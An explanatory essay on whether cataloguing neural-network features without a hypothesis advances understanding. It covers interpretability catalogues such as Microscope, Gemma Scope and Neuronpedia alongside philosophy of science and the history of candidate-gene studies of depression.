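# Does cataloguing features without a hypothesis advance understanding of neural networks?

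## What is a feature catalogue, and what would make it hypothesis-free?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers set up a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but they don't specify what each number does, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. One way is to go through the network part by part and write down what each part responds to. The result is a feature catalogue, a systematic list of a network's internal parts, usually with a short description of each.

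Since 2020, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have published feature catalogues with about a thousand to tens of millions of entries. They made most of those entries without first asking what a particular behaviour of the network depends on. It is an open question how much these catalogues explain, and it is hard to debate without clear definitions of "hypothesis-free" and "understanding".

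### A network small enough to follow

InceptionV1 is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, each of which combines its input numbers into a single number, its *activation*. The neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input, and the last layer outputs a score for each category.

Midway through, one neuron responds to wheels and another to windows, and a neuron in the next layer responds to cars. OpenAI's *Microscope*, an online atlas of vision networks, lists them as 4b:373, 4b:237 and 4c:447. Leave out everything else, invent some numbers to keep the sums easy, and the car neuron works like this:

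$$\text{car} = \max(0,\ \text{wheel} + \text{window} - 1)$$

A photograph of a car switches on both earlier neurons, so the car neuron's activation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, and a house has windows but no wheels, so both give 0. The multipliers on wheel and window (both 1 here) are called *weights*, and training sets them.

Most of the field's vocabulary fits on this example. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. The three neurons and the weights between them form a *circuit*, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. To *intervene* is to change an activation or a weight and watch what follows: show the network a car, force the wheel neuron to 0, and the car neuron drops to 0 as well. A *probe* starts from the other end. A researcher picks a property, say "contains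 a car", gathers photographs with and without it, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two piles apart from a layer's activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there in the layer, though the network may make no use of it. (People also speak of "probing a model" more loosely, for any experiment on its internals.)

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced a project to study InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, reports that the layer after the car neuron spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, with no car neuron of its own. A second toy example, a layer with only two neurons, shows how this can work. A dog facing left produces the activations (1, 0), a dog facing right produces (0, 1), and a car produces (1, 1), so the two neurons represent three features. A later neuron can recover the car by adding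 the two activations and subtracting 1, and it is wrong only when a photograph contains dogs facing both ways.

Researchers call this arrangement *superposition*. The network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The car feature is now a *direction*, a fixed combination of neurons in the layer, rather than a single neuron. Each of the two neurons has become *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In InceptionV1, a real network, one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for a subtle shape that the three might share and found none. They also explained why polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25, which can't be considered one at a time.

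The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite each layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If the original network stores features as overlapping directions, each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, may match a single feature, whereas each neuron responded to a mixture. For the two-neuron layer above, a good dictionary would have three latents.

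### What researchers have catalogued

The early catalogues list neurons. Microscope, which OpenAI launched in 2020, shows images of what activates each neuron in a set of well-studied vision networks, and gives every neuron its own link so that anyone can check a claim about it. *Zoom In*, published the same year, sorts the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same thing at different angles. It describes some families as probably real and many others as categories of convenience. It also reports that the depth of study varied, from whole articles on a few neurons to a few minutes on others.

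Researchers next catalogued language models, and they automated the work. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Later catalogues listed features from trained dictionaries instead of neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. For broader coverage, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained dictionaries for every layer of two of Google's open models and some layers of a third. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries on a newer and larger family of models. Readers can now browse many of these collections on Neuronpedia, an open-source site that Johnny Lin created.

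| Who | Year | Network | Unit | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microscope | 2020 | eight vision networks (nine by another count in the same announcement) | neurons | every significant layer and neuron |
| OpenAI, early-vision survey | 2020 | InceptionV1, first five layers | neurons | 1,056 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4's explanations | 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neurons | 307,200 |
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | latents | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 |
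| Lieberum and colleagues | 2024 | Gemma 2: all layers of 2B and 9B, some of 27B | latents | over 30 million, in more than 400 dictionaries |
| McDougall and colleagues | 2025 | Gemma 3: all layers, five sizes from 270M to 27B | latents | about 16,000 to 1 million per dictionary |
| Neuronpedia | October 2026 | some forty language models | latents and other vectors | over 50 million searchable |

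These large counts overstate how many useful entries the catalogues contain. Templeton and colleagues called a latent "dead" if it never activated in a sample of ten million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, as was 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves the 34-million dictionary with about 12 million working entries. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of their 30 million features probably overlap. Of GPT-4's 307,200 explanations, a little over a thousand scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's scale, where 1 is perfect, and the vast majority scored poorly.

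A more basic reason for caution is that researchers choose a dictionary's size before training starts. So the figure of 34 million features reflects that choice more than it reflects Claude, unlike a count of 307,200 neurons, which is a property of the network itself.

### One entry, up close

Entry 20156 in one Gemma Scope dictionary is fairly typical. The dictionary has 131,072 latents and covers layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia shows two labels for the entry, both written by language models. GPT-4o mini's label is "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's is "dashboard". The latent is active on 0.003% of tokens.

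Two lists of tokens appear below the labels. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the lists show which scores this latent raises and lowers most. The raised tokens are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with a top value of 2.17. The second list is very likely noise, since it mixes unrelated tokens such as "wine", "Bitter" and the symbol that opens a comment in some programming languages, and none of their scores moves by more than 0.36.

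On a full page, readers can also see the passages that activate the latent most, test their own text, and vote on a label or write a better one, according to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages. Entry 20156 had no human comments.

The "dashboard" latent is an easy case because it promotes the same word that its labels mention. Another Neuronpedia entry, labelled "documentation links and related topics", is for a latent that raises the scores of "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation" but *lowers* the score of "documentation" itself, in English and in Spanish. One plausible reading is that this latent becomes active on a heading or link and helps to predict the section titles that follow. The label describes only what activates the latent, not which words it promotes. Neither entry records which earlier parts of the network feed its latent or which later parts use it.

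### What "hypothesis-free" can mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides research on network internals into two approaches. In concept-based work, the researcher proposes a concept and then looks for a part of the network that corresponds to it; probes are a standard tool. In reverse engineering, the researcher breaks the network into parts and then asks what each part does. Cataloguing is reverse engineering on a large scale. People are tempted to call it hypothesis-free because the researcher finds the parts before asking what they do. That phrase can refer to three separate claims.

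The weakest sense of "hypothesis-free" is *no prediction*, meaning the cataloguer makes no claim about what will turn up. A stronger sense is *no chosen unit*, meaning the cataloguer also takes no position on whether the network's parts are neurons, directions or something spread over several layers. The strongest is *no assumptions in the measurement*, which would require that the instrument, its settings and the input data add nothing of their own to the list. A catalogue can easily make no predictions and still take its units for granted.

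The cataloguers claim to work without predictions, and they have a decent example. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of an image patch and coarse texture on the other. Nobody on the team had expected these "high-low frequency detectors", which puzzled them at first. The neurons made sense in retrospect, because a sharp object in front of a blurred background produces that contrast at its edge. OpenAI says the quick browsing that Microscope allows helped in finding them. The survey of early vision made the general case with a comparison to Mendeleev, who by legend shuffled cards of the chemical elements into groups before anyone had a theory of why they grouped.

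A hypothesis-free catalogue would also have no chosen unit, but the same researchers are open about choosing one. *Zoom In* opens with the claim that "Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" and adds that features correspond to directions. Olah and colleagues label these claims speculative. They modelled them on three propositions about cells that Theodor Schwann put forward in 1839, one of which, on how cells form, was badly wrong. Templeton and colleagues say their approach rests on two hypotheses, superposition and the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, and they present dictionary learning as the natural method for someone who believes both. Lieberum and colleagues prefer the word "latent" to avoid assuming that what the dictionary learned is what the network uses. Some resources that build on this work are less careful. Neuronpedia's guide, for example,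 introduces a feature as a "thing that the model knows".

The features a catalogue lists depend on the unit it examines. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the network that the 2020 survey had covered neuron by neuron. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set and were not apparent from any single neuron. Finding them did not require any new predictions.

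None of these works claims to measure features without assumptions, and it is hard to see how one could, because someone has to choose the layer, the text and the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there, which is itself a small hypothesis.

*Zoom In* describes interpretability as a natural science to argue for testable claims, not for observation without a hypothesis. In 2020 the field had no agreed way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks and others wanted user studies, and Olah and colleagues complained that the standards in use tended to measure whether a method was useful rather than whether its findings were true. They proposed studying a network somewhat as a biologist studies an organism, by making empirical claims about it and requiring those claims to be falsifiable.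 They argued that claims about circuits meet this standard because a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights.

So a catalogue is hypothesis-free, at most, until somebody labels the features. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as breaking the network down, forming hypotheses about what the components do, and testing them. A label like "dashboard" is such a hypothesis, and probably nobody has carefully tested the labels for most of the fifty million vectors on Neuronpedia.

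### Four tests of understanding

Sharkey and colleagues say that someone understands how a network makes its decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve a practical goal such as controlling it better. This definition is sensible but broad. Four narrower tests make it easier to say what a given catalogue has achieved.

*Predicting behaviour on new inputs.* Anyone who claims that neuron 4c:447 detects cars should be able to predict which unseen photographs will activate it. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors this way, using artificial curves drawn at many angles with varied curvature and backgrounds. The neurons fired for curves near the expected angle, but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

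A correct account of when a neuron activates may not explain its role in the network or predict the effect of intervening on it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Both explanations fit every observation of when the neuron activates, but they imply different effects from switching it off. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons in two modes. One checks whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept in the explanation, and the other checks whether the neuron plays a causal part in how the network handles that concept.

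Olah and colleagues also tried to build curve detectors by hand, setting all the weights according to their account of how the network's own detectors work. They report that the handmade version significantly mimics the originals. Building a curve detector requires much more knowledge than labelling one, because the builder has to know that the network assembles it from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers.

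The weights already describe the network completely, but nobody finds them enlightening. Some mechanisms can be described more briefly. In InceptionV1, a five-by-five grid of weights links an early curve detector to a later one. The phrase "look for a matching small curve at each point along the big one" replaces those 25 numbers and covers every pair of detectors at similar angles. Not everything will compress so well, and OpenAI says that some neurons may behave in ways that are impossible to describe succinctly.

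The large catalogues do badly on brevity when taken whole. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 has over one trillion trained parameters. The five Gemma 3 models it covers have about 44 billion in total, or 88 billion if the chat versions are counted separately, so the catalogue has more than ten times as many parameters as the models it describes. This comparison is a little unfair because the release contains many alternative dictionaries for the same layers, and nobody needs all of them at once. The list for any single token is also far shorter. In each of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on average. Those latents accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the dictionary has no entry for the rest.

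## Can an experiment do without a hypothesis?

Researchers who catalogue features of neural networks mostly collect them first and form questions afterwards, the reverse of what students are taught. *Hypothesis-Limited Research* (1999), an editorial in the journal *Genome Research*, describes the textbook sequence as devising a hypothesis, designing experiments that will prove or disprove it, and then collecting the data. Some scientists and philosophers have argued that the hypothesis has to come first, because data gathered without one are worthless, or because nobody can really gather data without one. If they are right, a supposedly hypothesis-free catalogue is either useless or based on a hypothesis after all.

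### Pebbles and notebooks

Darwin found it odd that anyone could fail to see that an observation must count for or against some view to be of any use. He said so in *To Henry Fawcett*, a letter thanking the economist for defending the method of *On the Origin of Species* at a scientific meeting in Manchester in September 1861. In the discussion at the meeting, Edwin Lankester, a professor of natural history, had said that Darwin's facts had a very different value from his hypothesis. Darwin recalled that some thirty years earlier it had been fashionable to say that geologists ought only to observe and not theorise. Someone had remarked that, by that rule, a man might as well go into a gravel pit, count the pebbles and describe their colours.

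Anyone can count pebbles, but Darwin complains in his letter that the count is no use. In the same letter, he mentions a pamphlet from Moscow by Hermann Trautschold, who had known for years about transitional forms among the local fossils but did not value the specimens until he read the *Origin* in German. The theory made the fossils important, but Trautschold had noticed them without it.

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, made the stronger claim that all observations are interpretations in the light of theories. He liked to illustrate it with a lecture he gave to physicists in Vienna in the 1920s. As Murphy (2025) retells it, Popper told them to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed, and they asked what he wanted them to observe. Elsewhere in the book, Popper imagined a person who writes down everything he observes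 for the rest of his life and leaves the notebook to the Royal Society, asking its members to make science out of it.

Popper concluded that observation is always selective and needs a task, an interest, a point of view or a problem. This is hard to deny, but none of these is a hypothesis. If he had told the physicists to watch what a compass needle does near a live wire, they could have started at once with no idea of the result.

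Popper's second argument was about what observations can support. In 1919 he described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who had not seen the child but easily explained the case using his theory of inferiority feelings. Popper asked how he could be so sure. Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that the new case presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold. Adler had interpreted each earlier case using his theory, then counted it as further confirmation. Popper proposed counting an observation as support only if someone made it to test the theory, having agreed beforehand which results would refute it.

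This second argument counts more against labels than against lists. A label that a language model writes to fit a latent's top passages has the same weakness as Adler's explanations, and producing fifty million such labels doesn't make any of them better supported. A label becomes testable when it rules something out. "Dashboard" rules out strong activation on text unrelated to dashboards, while "documentation links and related topics" rules out much less, since almost anything on a software website could count as a related topic.

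### Hempel's argument from relevance

Popper left open the possibility that a problem is enough to start an investigation. Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, argued that it isn't. In *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his textbook *Philosophy of Natural Science*, he attacked a view he called narrow inductivism. On this view, an ideal scientist first records all the facts, then analyses and classifies them, then infers generalisations, and finally tests those further. The first two stages exclude guesses about how the facts are connected, because such guesses might bias the results.

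His main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital. In 1844 childbed fever killed 8.2% of the mothers in the hospital's First Maternity Division and 2.3% in the adjacent Second Division. Semmelweis considered whether the women in the First Division were falling ill from fear of a priest, who walked through five of its wards with a bell-ringer on his way to the dying. He persuaded the priest to take another route in silence, but the deaths continued. He also had the women deliver on their sides, as they did in the Second Division, and that made no difference either.

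In 1847 a student's scalpel punctured the finger of Semmelweis's colleague during an autopsy, and the colleague died with the same symptoms as the mothers. Semmelweis suspected that doctors and students were carrying matter from corpses on their hands. He ordered them to wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and in 1848 mortality in the First Division fell to 1.27%, slightly below the Second's.

Hempel's argument can be set out like this:

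1. Nobody can record all the facts, because there are infinitely many, down to the shape of every grain of sand.
2. An investigator therefore has to select, and should select the relevant facts.
3. A problem doesn't determine which facts are relevant. Semmelweis had one problem throughout, but the priest's route mattered for one proposed answer and clean hands for another.
4. A finding is relevant to a hypothesis if the hypothesis implies either that it will occur or that it won't.
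5. So facts are relevant or irrelevant only in relation to a hypothesis.
6. The same goes for classification. Semmelweis could have sorted his patients by age, address or diet, and would have learnt nothing about who was going to die.

Hempel concluded that the advice to gather data without a guiding hypothesis is "self-defeating".

The argument rules out trying to record everything, but it is a weaker objection to recording a lot. Relevance, as step 4 defines it, is a logical relation, so it doesn't depend on whether the data or the hypothesis came first. The death rates of 1844 were relevant to the contaminated-hands hypothesis even though Semmelweis didn't think of it until 1847. Hempel agreed that testing a hypothesis includes checking it against findings that predate it. So the argument establishes that data can't serve as evidence until there is a hypothesis they are relevant to, but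 it doesn't establish that the hypothesis must exist before the data do.

The collector still has to guess what future hypotheses will need. Hempel noted that social scientists who turn to census records are sometimes disappointed that nobody recorded the variable they care about. He added that he wasn't criticising the census, whose staff no doubt try to choose facts that will prove useful. Users of feature catalogues can be disappointed in the same way. Neuronpedia's "dashboard" entry, for example, doesn't help someone whose hypothesis is about the earlier parts of the network that feed the latent.

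Hempel also doubted that any mechanical procedure could replace the guessing. If someone measures the length of a copper rod at several temperatures and has a routine fit a curve through the points, they have already assumed, by choosing those two quantities, that length depends on temperature alone. The same routine would fail on the volume and temperature of a gas under a movable piston, because volume also depends on pressure. Training a sparse autoencoder is a more elaborate form of curve fitting, in which the procedure finds the best dictionary of a kind that a researcher has already chosen.

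### Experiments that explore

Hempel's examples are all tests of proposed answers. From the late 1990s a group of historians and philosophers argued that many good experiments don't test a proposed answer.

Friedrich Steinle's *Entering New Fields* (1997) draws on early electromagnetism. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current deflects a nearby compass needle. The effect fitted badly with what physicists knew about forces, and the direction of the deflection changed confusingly with the position of the needle. André-Marie Ampère varied the arrangement. The Earth's magnetism interfered with the readings, so he built a needle that the Earth could not turn, and found that it settled at right angles to the wire. He needed a new concept, the left and right of a current, to state which way the needle pointed.

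Steinle called this exploratory experimentation. The experimenter varies many conditions, finds out which ones an effect requires and which merely modify it, and looks for regularities and concepts to express them. It is typical of periods when researchers have no theory, or even vocabulary, that they trust.

This is a decent answer to step 3 of Hempel's argument. Ampère found out what was relevant by changing things. If moving the needle changes the result, position matters, and nobody had to deduce that from a hypothesis. Hempel could reply that Ampère moved the needle, and didn't change his coat, because he already suspected that position mattered more than clothing. He surely did, but a suspicion that position might matter somehow is very weak, because it doesn't predict what the needle will do, whereas Semmelweis's hypothesis about the priest predicted a fall in deaths.

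Richard Burian (1997) made a similar case from biology in *Exploratory Experimentation and the Role of Histochemical Techniques in the Work of Jean Brachet*. Brachet, a Belgian embryologist, used chemical stains to find where nucleic acids occur in cells and embryos. According to Burian, these techniques did much to shape the research, and no single theory governed it.

Laura Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, asked why exploration had become so common in molecular biology. She attributed this partly to the instruments. A narrow instrument measures one or a few quantities, so a scientist needs a good reason to choose them. A wide instrument, such as a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, makes that choice less pressing. Franklin also distinguished background theory from local theory. Biologists know from background theory that gene activity could matter,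 but they can often start without a local theory of which genes to expect. A sparse autoencoder is a wide instrument in this sense because it gives a value for every latent in its dictionary on each token, even if nobody had a reason to examine that latent.

Kenneth Waters (2007), in *The Nature and Context of Exploratory Experimentation*, distinguishes *theory-directed* from *theory-informed* experiments. In a theory-directed experiment, a theory of the phenomenon focuses attention on a limited range of possible findings. Exploratory experiments are only theory-informed, meaning that researchers rely on theory to build the apparatus and read its output, but don't use a theory of the phenomenon to narrow down what they might find.

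InceptionV1 can provide an example of each. A researcher who believes that the network assembles cars from wheels and windows can set the wheel neuron to 0 and check whether the car neuron's activation falls. Her theory predicts that it will, so the experiment is theory-directed. Another researcher might collect the images that most activate each neuron in the layer. His choice of unit also relies on theory, since he assumes that single neurons are worth studying, but he doesn't predict what neuron 373 will respond to.

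Waters's distinction therefore gives cataloguers a respectable place in science, but not all of them experiment as Ampère did. He changed one thing after another and watched how the needle responded. A catalogue that records which passages in a fixed sample of text activate each latent involves no such variation, so making one is closer to a naturalist's observation than to Ampère's experiments. The tests of curve detectors with artificial curves fit Steinle's description much better, but they covered only a few neurons.

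### Weinberg against Golub

Whether people can do science without hypotheses is a separate question from whether they should spend much money on it. In April 2010, two cancer researchers published opposing essays on the second question in *Nature*. Robert Weinberg, whose laboratory helped to find the first human cancer-causing gene, wrote *Point: Hypotheses first*. He complained that biologists had little to show for the time and money they had put into cancer genomics, and that the large projects were undermining established ways of doing and building science. Todd Golub of the Broad Institute, a genomics centre, answered in *Counterpoint: Data first* that large, unbiased surveys of tumours were taking cancer treatment in directions that traditional molecular biology could never have predicted.

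Weinberg and Golub disagreed about what the surveys had yielded and what else the money could have bought. Weinberg didn't claim that the surveys were impossible, nor did Golub claim that hypotheses were dispensable. A philosophical argument can't settle their disagreement, because the answer depends on the record of particular projects, which was short in 2010.

### The gorilla in the data

In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) tested whether a hypothesis can stop people from seeing what is in front of them. They based the experiment on a well-known psychology study in which people count basketball passes in a film and about half of them miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks into the middle of the game.

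The two biologists invented a dataset that gave the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day, with men and women in separate files. A plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. The biologists asked one group of students to consider three hypotheses: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. They also asked this group whether they could conclude anything else. They asked the other group only what they concluded from the dataset.

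| Group | Found the gorilla | Missed it | Share who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses to test | 5 | 14 | 26% |
| No hypothesis | 9 | 5 | 64% |

Yanai and Lercher reported that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of finding it were 9 to 5 for students without a hypothesis and 5 to 14 for those with one, a ratio of about 5 (they give 4.8). As proportions, 64% of the first group and 26% of the second found it, so students without a hypothesis were about two and a half times as likely to do so.

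With 33 students the result is fragile, although its P value of 0.034 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The counts in the table come from *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, in which Wagenmakers and Gronau found the idea plausible and reanalysed the data to measure the strength of the evidence. They calculated that the results were about six times more likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. If the analysis also allows for the possibility that a hypothesis helps people notice it, the factor drops to about three. Using the factor of six, someone who began at even odds should end up about 86% confident that the effect is real. Wagenmakers and Gronau hoped that somebody would run a larger experiment.

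In a comparison of 44 students, those with hypotheses were also more likely to skip the exercise or give up early, although the difference could easily be chance (P = 0.21). Perhaps the three questions about step counts bored them. If so, the experiment measured the effect of being given an assignment as much as the effect of having a hypothesis.

In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) objected to the design of the gorilla experiment. They argued that a waving gorilla has nothing to do with health, so missing it is no more a scientific failure than a meteorologist's missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. They added that everyone recognises a gorilla on sight, whereas a real discovery usually looks unremarkable until someone has the right question. They cited a study in which 83% of radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed an inserted gorilla 48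 times the size of a nodule. They presumed that the radiologists would have found it if someone had told them to look for an animal.

Their main claim was that nobody explores data without a hypothesis, because even a fishing expedition needs a net, and the choice of net reflects a guess about the fish. They counted expectations, hunches and statistical tools as "proto-hypotheses" and admitted that this might seem to stretch the word. *Hypothesis-Free?*, an opinion piece in the biology magazine The Scientist, makes a similar argument, because biologists use genome sequences by hypothesising about how genes are related. But biologists can form those hypotheses after the sequencing, so they don't show that sequencing requires a hypothesis.

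In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher replied that their critics had changed the definition of a hypothesis. To most scientists, they argued, a hypothesis is the idea being tested. Everything else a scientist knows is background knowledge, and scientists should use as much of it as they can. If every mental construct counts as a hypothesis, then all conscious activity involves one and the term no longer distinguishes anything. Yanai and Lercher added that the gorilla only served to show whether students had plotted their data, which any analyst should do.

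Yanai and Lercher have the better of the argument about the word, since Waters's distinction disappears too if theory-informed work counts as hypothesis-driven.

Felin and colleagues have a stronger point about surprise. Yanai and Lercher had cited the discovery of an odd electrical current in the heart, which its discoverers nicknamed "funny", as a case where data came before any hypothesis. One of the critics, Denis Noble, had worked on that research. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin and colleagues answered that the current was funny only because the team had a model of heart rhythm. The current matched the model in its timing and voltage range but did not reverse where the model predicted.

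So people can't be surprised without expectations, although those expectations needn't be about what they find. The gorilla experiment's comparison is also incomplete. Yanai and Lercher accept that free exploration produces many spurious patterns, which later tests have to eliminate, but *A hypothesis is a liability* doesn't report how many false conclusions each group reached.

### How interpretability researchers describe their own work

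Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, divides a research project into four stages. The researcher chooses a problem (*ideation*), builds up intuitions and hunches (*exploration*), tests hypotheses (*understanding*) and writes up the work (*distillation*).

He gives nearly opposite advice for the two middle stages. An explorer doesn't need a plan as long as she is learning, and should try to gain information as fast as possible. Once she has a hypothesis, she should treat every result as false until proven otherwise, and be most suspicious of the exciting ones. This is close to Yanai and Lercher's view that exploration generates ideas and a separate, stricter activity tests them.

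Nanda's stages of research give only limited support to large catalogues, because in his scheme testing follows exploration. He tells beginners to practise on projects of one to five days, so they test their hunches within a week. People who publish a catalogue leave the testing to later researchers.

A more pessimistic view draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a mature science has a *paradigm*, a shared framework for deciding which problems and observations matter. Without one, all the facts that might bear on a subject seem equally relevant, and collecting them is almost random. This is Hempel's point about relevance, applied to a whole field. Olah and colleagues described interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic" in 2020, and some researchers have since argued that it still lacks a framework good enough to build on.

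The obvious candidate for a hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions. It guides a great deal of work, including most of the large catalogues, but in Popper's terms it rules out too little, so researchers can seldom tell what to conclude from a failure. If a researcher looks for a direction that stands for sarcasm and doesn't find one, the network may not represent sarcasm, it may represent sarcasm in some other form, or her examples may have been poor.

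Researchers may also lack the concept they need to interpret a component. In one joke from the field, a researcher studies a component that becomes more active when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. He decides that it must be polysemantic because he has never heard of entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which is what the component tracks. Recording more of the occasions on which it activates would only give him more apparently unrelated meanings.

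Steinle's account, unlike Kuhn's, suggests that the puzzled researcher could make progress before a theory arrives. Ampère also lacked the concepts he needed, and he got them by varying his apparatus. The researcher could similarly try slowly compressing an insulated gas. The gas would warm up but its entropy would stay the same, so the component's activation wouldn't change. This would tell him that the component doesn't respond to warmth as such, even if he didn't know the word "entropy".

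## What happened when biology catalogued first?

In 2010, Weinberg and Golub were arguing about projects that had yet to produce most of their results. Biologists have finished many more catalogues since then, and interpretability researchers, who like to compare trained networks to organisms, can check how they turned out. Biology's catalogues include genome scans for variants linked to disease, wiring maps of nervous systems, an inventory of the active parts of human DNA, and an older collection of nerve cells that each respond to one particular thing.

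### Eighteen genes for depression

The best case for cataloguing comes from genetics. Twin studies put the heritability of depression at about 37%, meaning that genetic differences account for roughly that share of the variation in who is prone to it. In the 1990s reading DNA was expensive, so researchers picked a gene they had reason to suspect and checked whether some version of it was more common in depressed people. Their favourite was *SLC6A4*, which helps to transport serotonin, a brain chemical that many of them thought was central to depression. The gene has a short and a long version, which are easy to tell apart by length.

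These suspected genes are called *candidate genes*. By 2013, when the review *The Genetics of Major Depression* was written, researchers had tested almost 200 of them, and a search on the subject returned more than 1,500 articles. Few research groups agreed. When a finding failed to replicate, some researchers proposed that the gene mattered only in people who had been through stressful events, and others that a different variant in the same gene was responsible. Both ideas were reasonable, but they also let researchers keep hypotheses that they might otherwise have abandoned.

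Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested all of these ideas together. They chose the 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten depression papers, registered their analyses in advance, and used data on 621,214 people. For 16 of the genes, most earlier studies had looked at one particular variant. Border and colleagues tested each of those variants against eight measures of depression, 128 tests in all, and counted a result as significant if its P value was below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. Chance alone should produce about 0.4 significant results (128 × 0.003). They found one, for a variant that changed a score of current symptoms by less than 2% per copy.

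They also ran 512 tests of whether childhood abuse, poverty or other hardship altered a variant's effect. Between one and two positive results would be expected by chance, but there were none. The data were good enough to reveal real effects, since they showed that childhood trauma by itself raised the odds of a lifetime diagnosis by about 65%. Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, said in CU Boulder's *Do ‘depression genes’ exist?* (2019) that the candidates as a set were "no more related to depression than any random gene out there".

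A *genome-wide association study*, or genome scan, starts without a hypothesis about which genes matter. Geneticists read a very large number of single-letter variants in each person's DNA and check whether each one is more common in patients. With a million independent tests, the usual threshold of 0.05 would let through 50,000 false positives, so they divide it by a million and accept only P values below 5 × 10⁻⁸. Genome scans are a wide instrument in Franklin's sense, and they showed why the earlier studies had gone wrong. The strongest variant in a large scan from 2018 raises the odds of depression by about 4%. A study would need around 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. In a review of 103 studies of genes and environments from 2000 to 2009, which Border and colleagues cite, the median sample was 345 people. Yet 96% of the novel findings were significant,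 compared with 27% of the replication attempts.

Border and colleagues ran a similar test on the scans, taking the 16 strongest variants from one scan and testing them in separate British data. Three passed, which was within the range of two to seven they expected with effects this small. None of the 16 candidate variants passed on the same measure of depression.

I think most geneticists would say that hypotheses caused only part of the damage, because the two groups also differed in sample size, significance thresholds and what they chose to publish.

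If researchers had tested their wrong guess about serotonin once, on 34,000 people, the field would have published one paper on it instead of a thousand. But the record does show that well-informed experts were very poor at guessing which parts of a complicated system matter.

One of the eighteen guesses may still prove right. In *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025), the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared 688,808 people with depression to 4.4 million without it. In one analysis of 18,737 genes, the strongest evidence was for *DRD2*, the gene for a dopamine receptor, which was on Border's list. A random set of eighteen genes would include the top one about once in a thousand tries. However, another ranking method put a neighbouring gene slightly ahead of *DRD2*.

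Genome scans are only partly comparable to feature catalogues, because geneticists start with a particular disease and list the variants associated with it, while most feature cataloguers start without anything to explain. A closer equivalent to a genome scan would be to choose one behaviour, test every latent in a dictionary against it, and correct for the number of tests.

### From a signal to a gene

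The 2025 scan found 697 associations in 635 regions of the genome, nearly half of them new. Adding up a person's variants gives a score that explains up to 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression among Europeans. In a random pair of one person with depression and one without, the person with depression has the higher score 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The consortium writes that the biological mechanisms "remain largely unidentified" after a decade of such scans.

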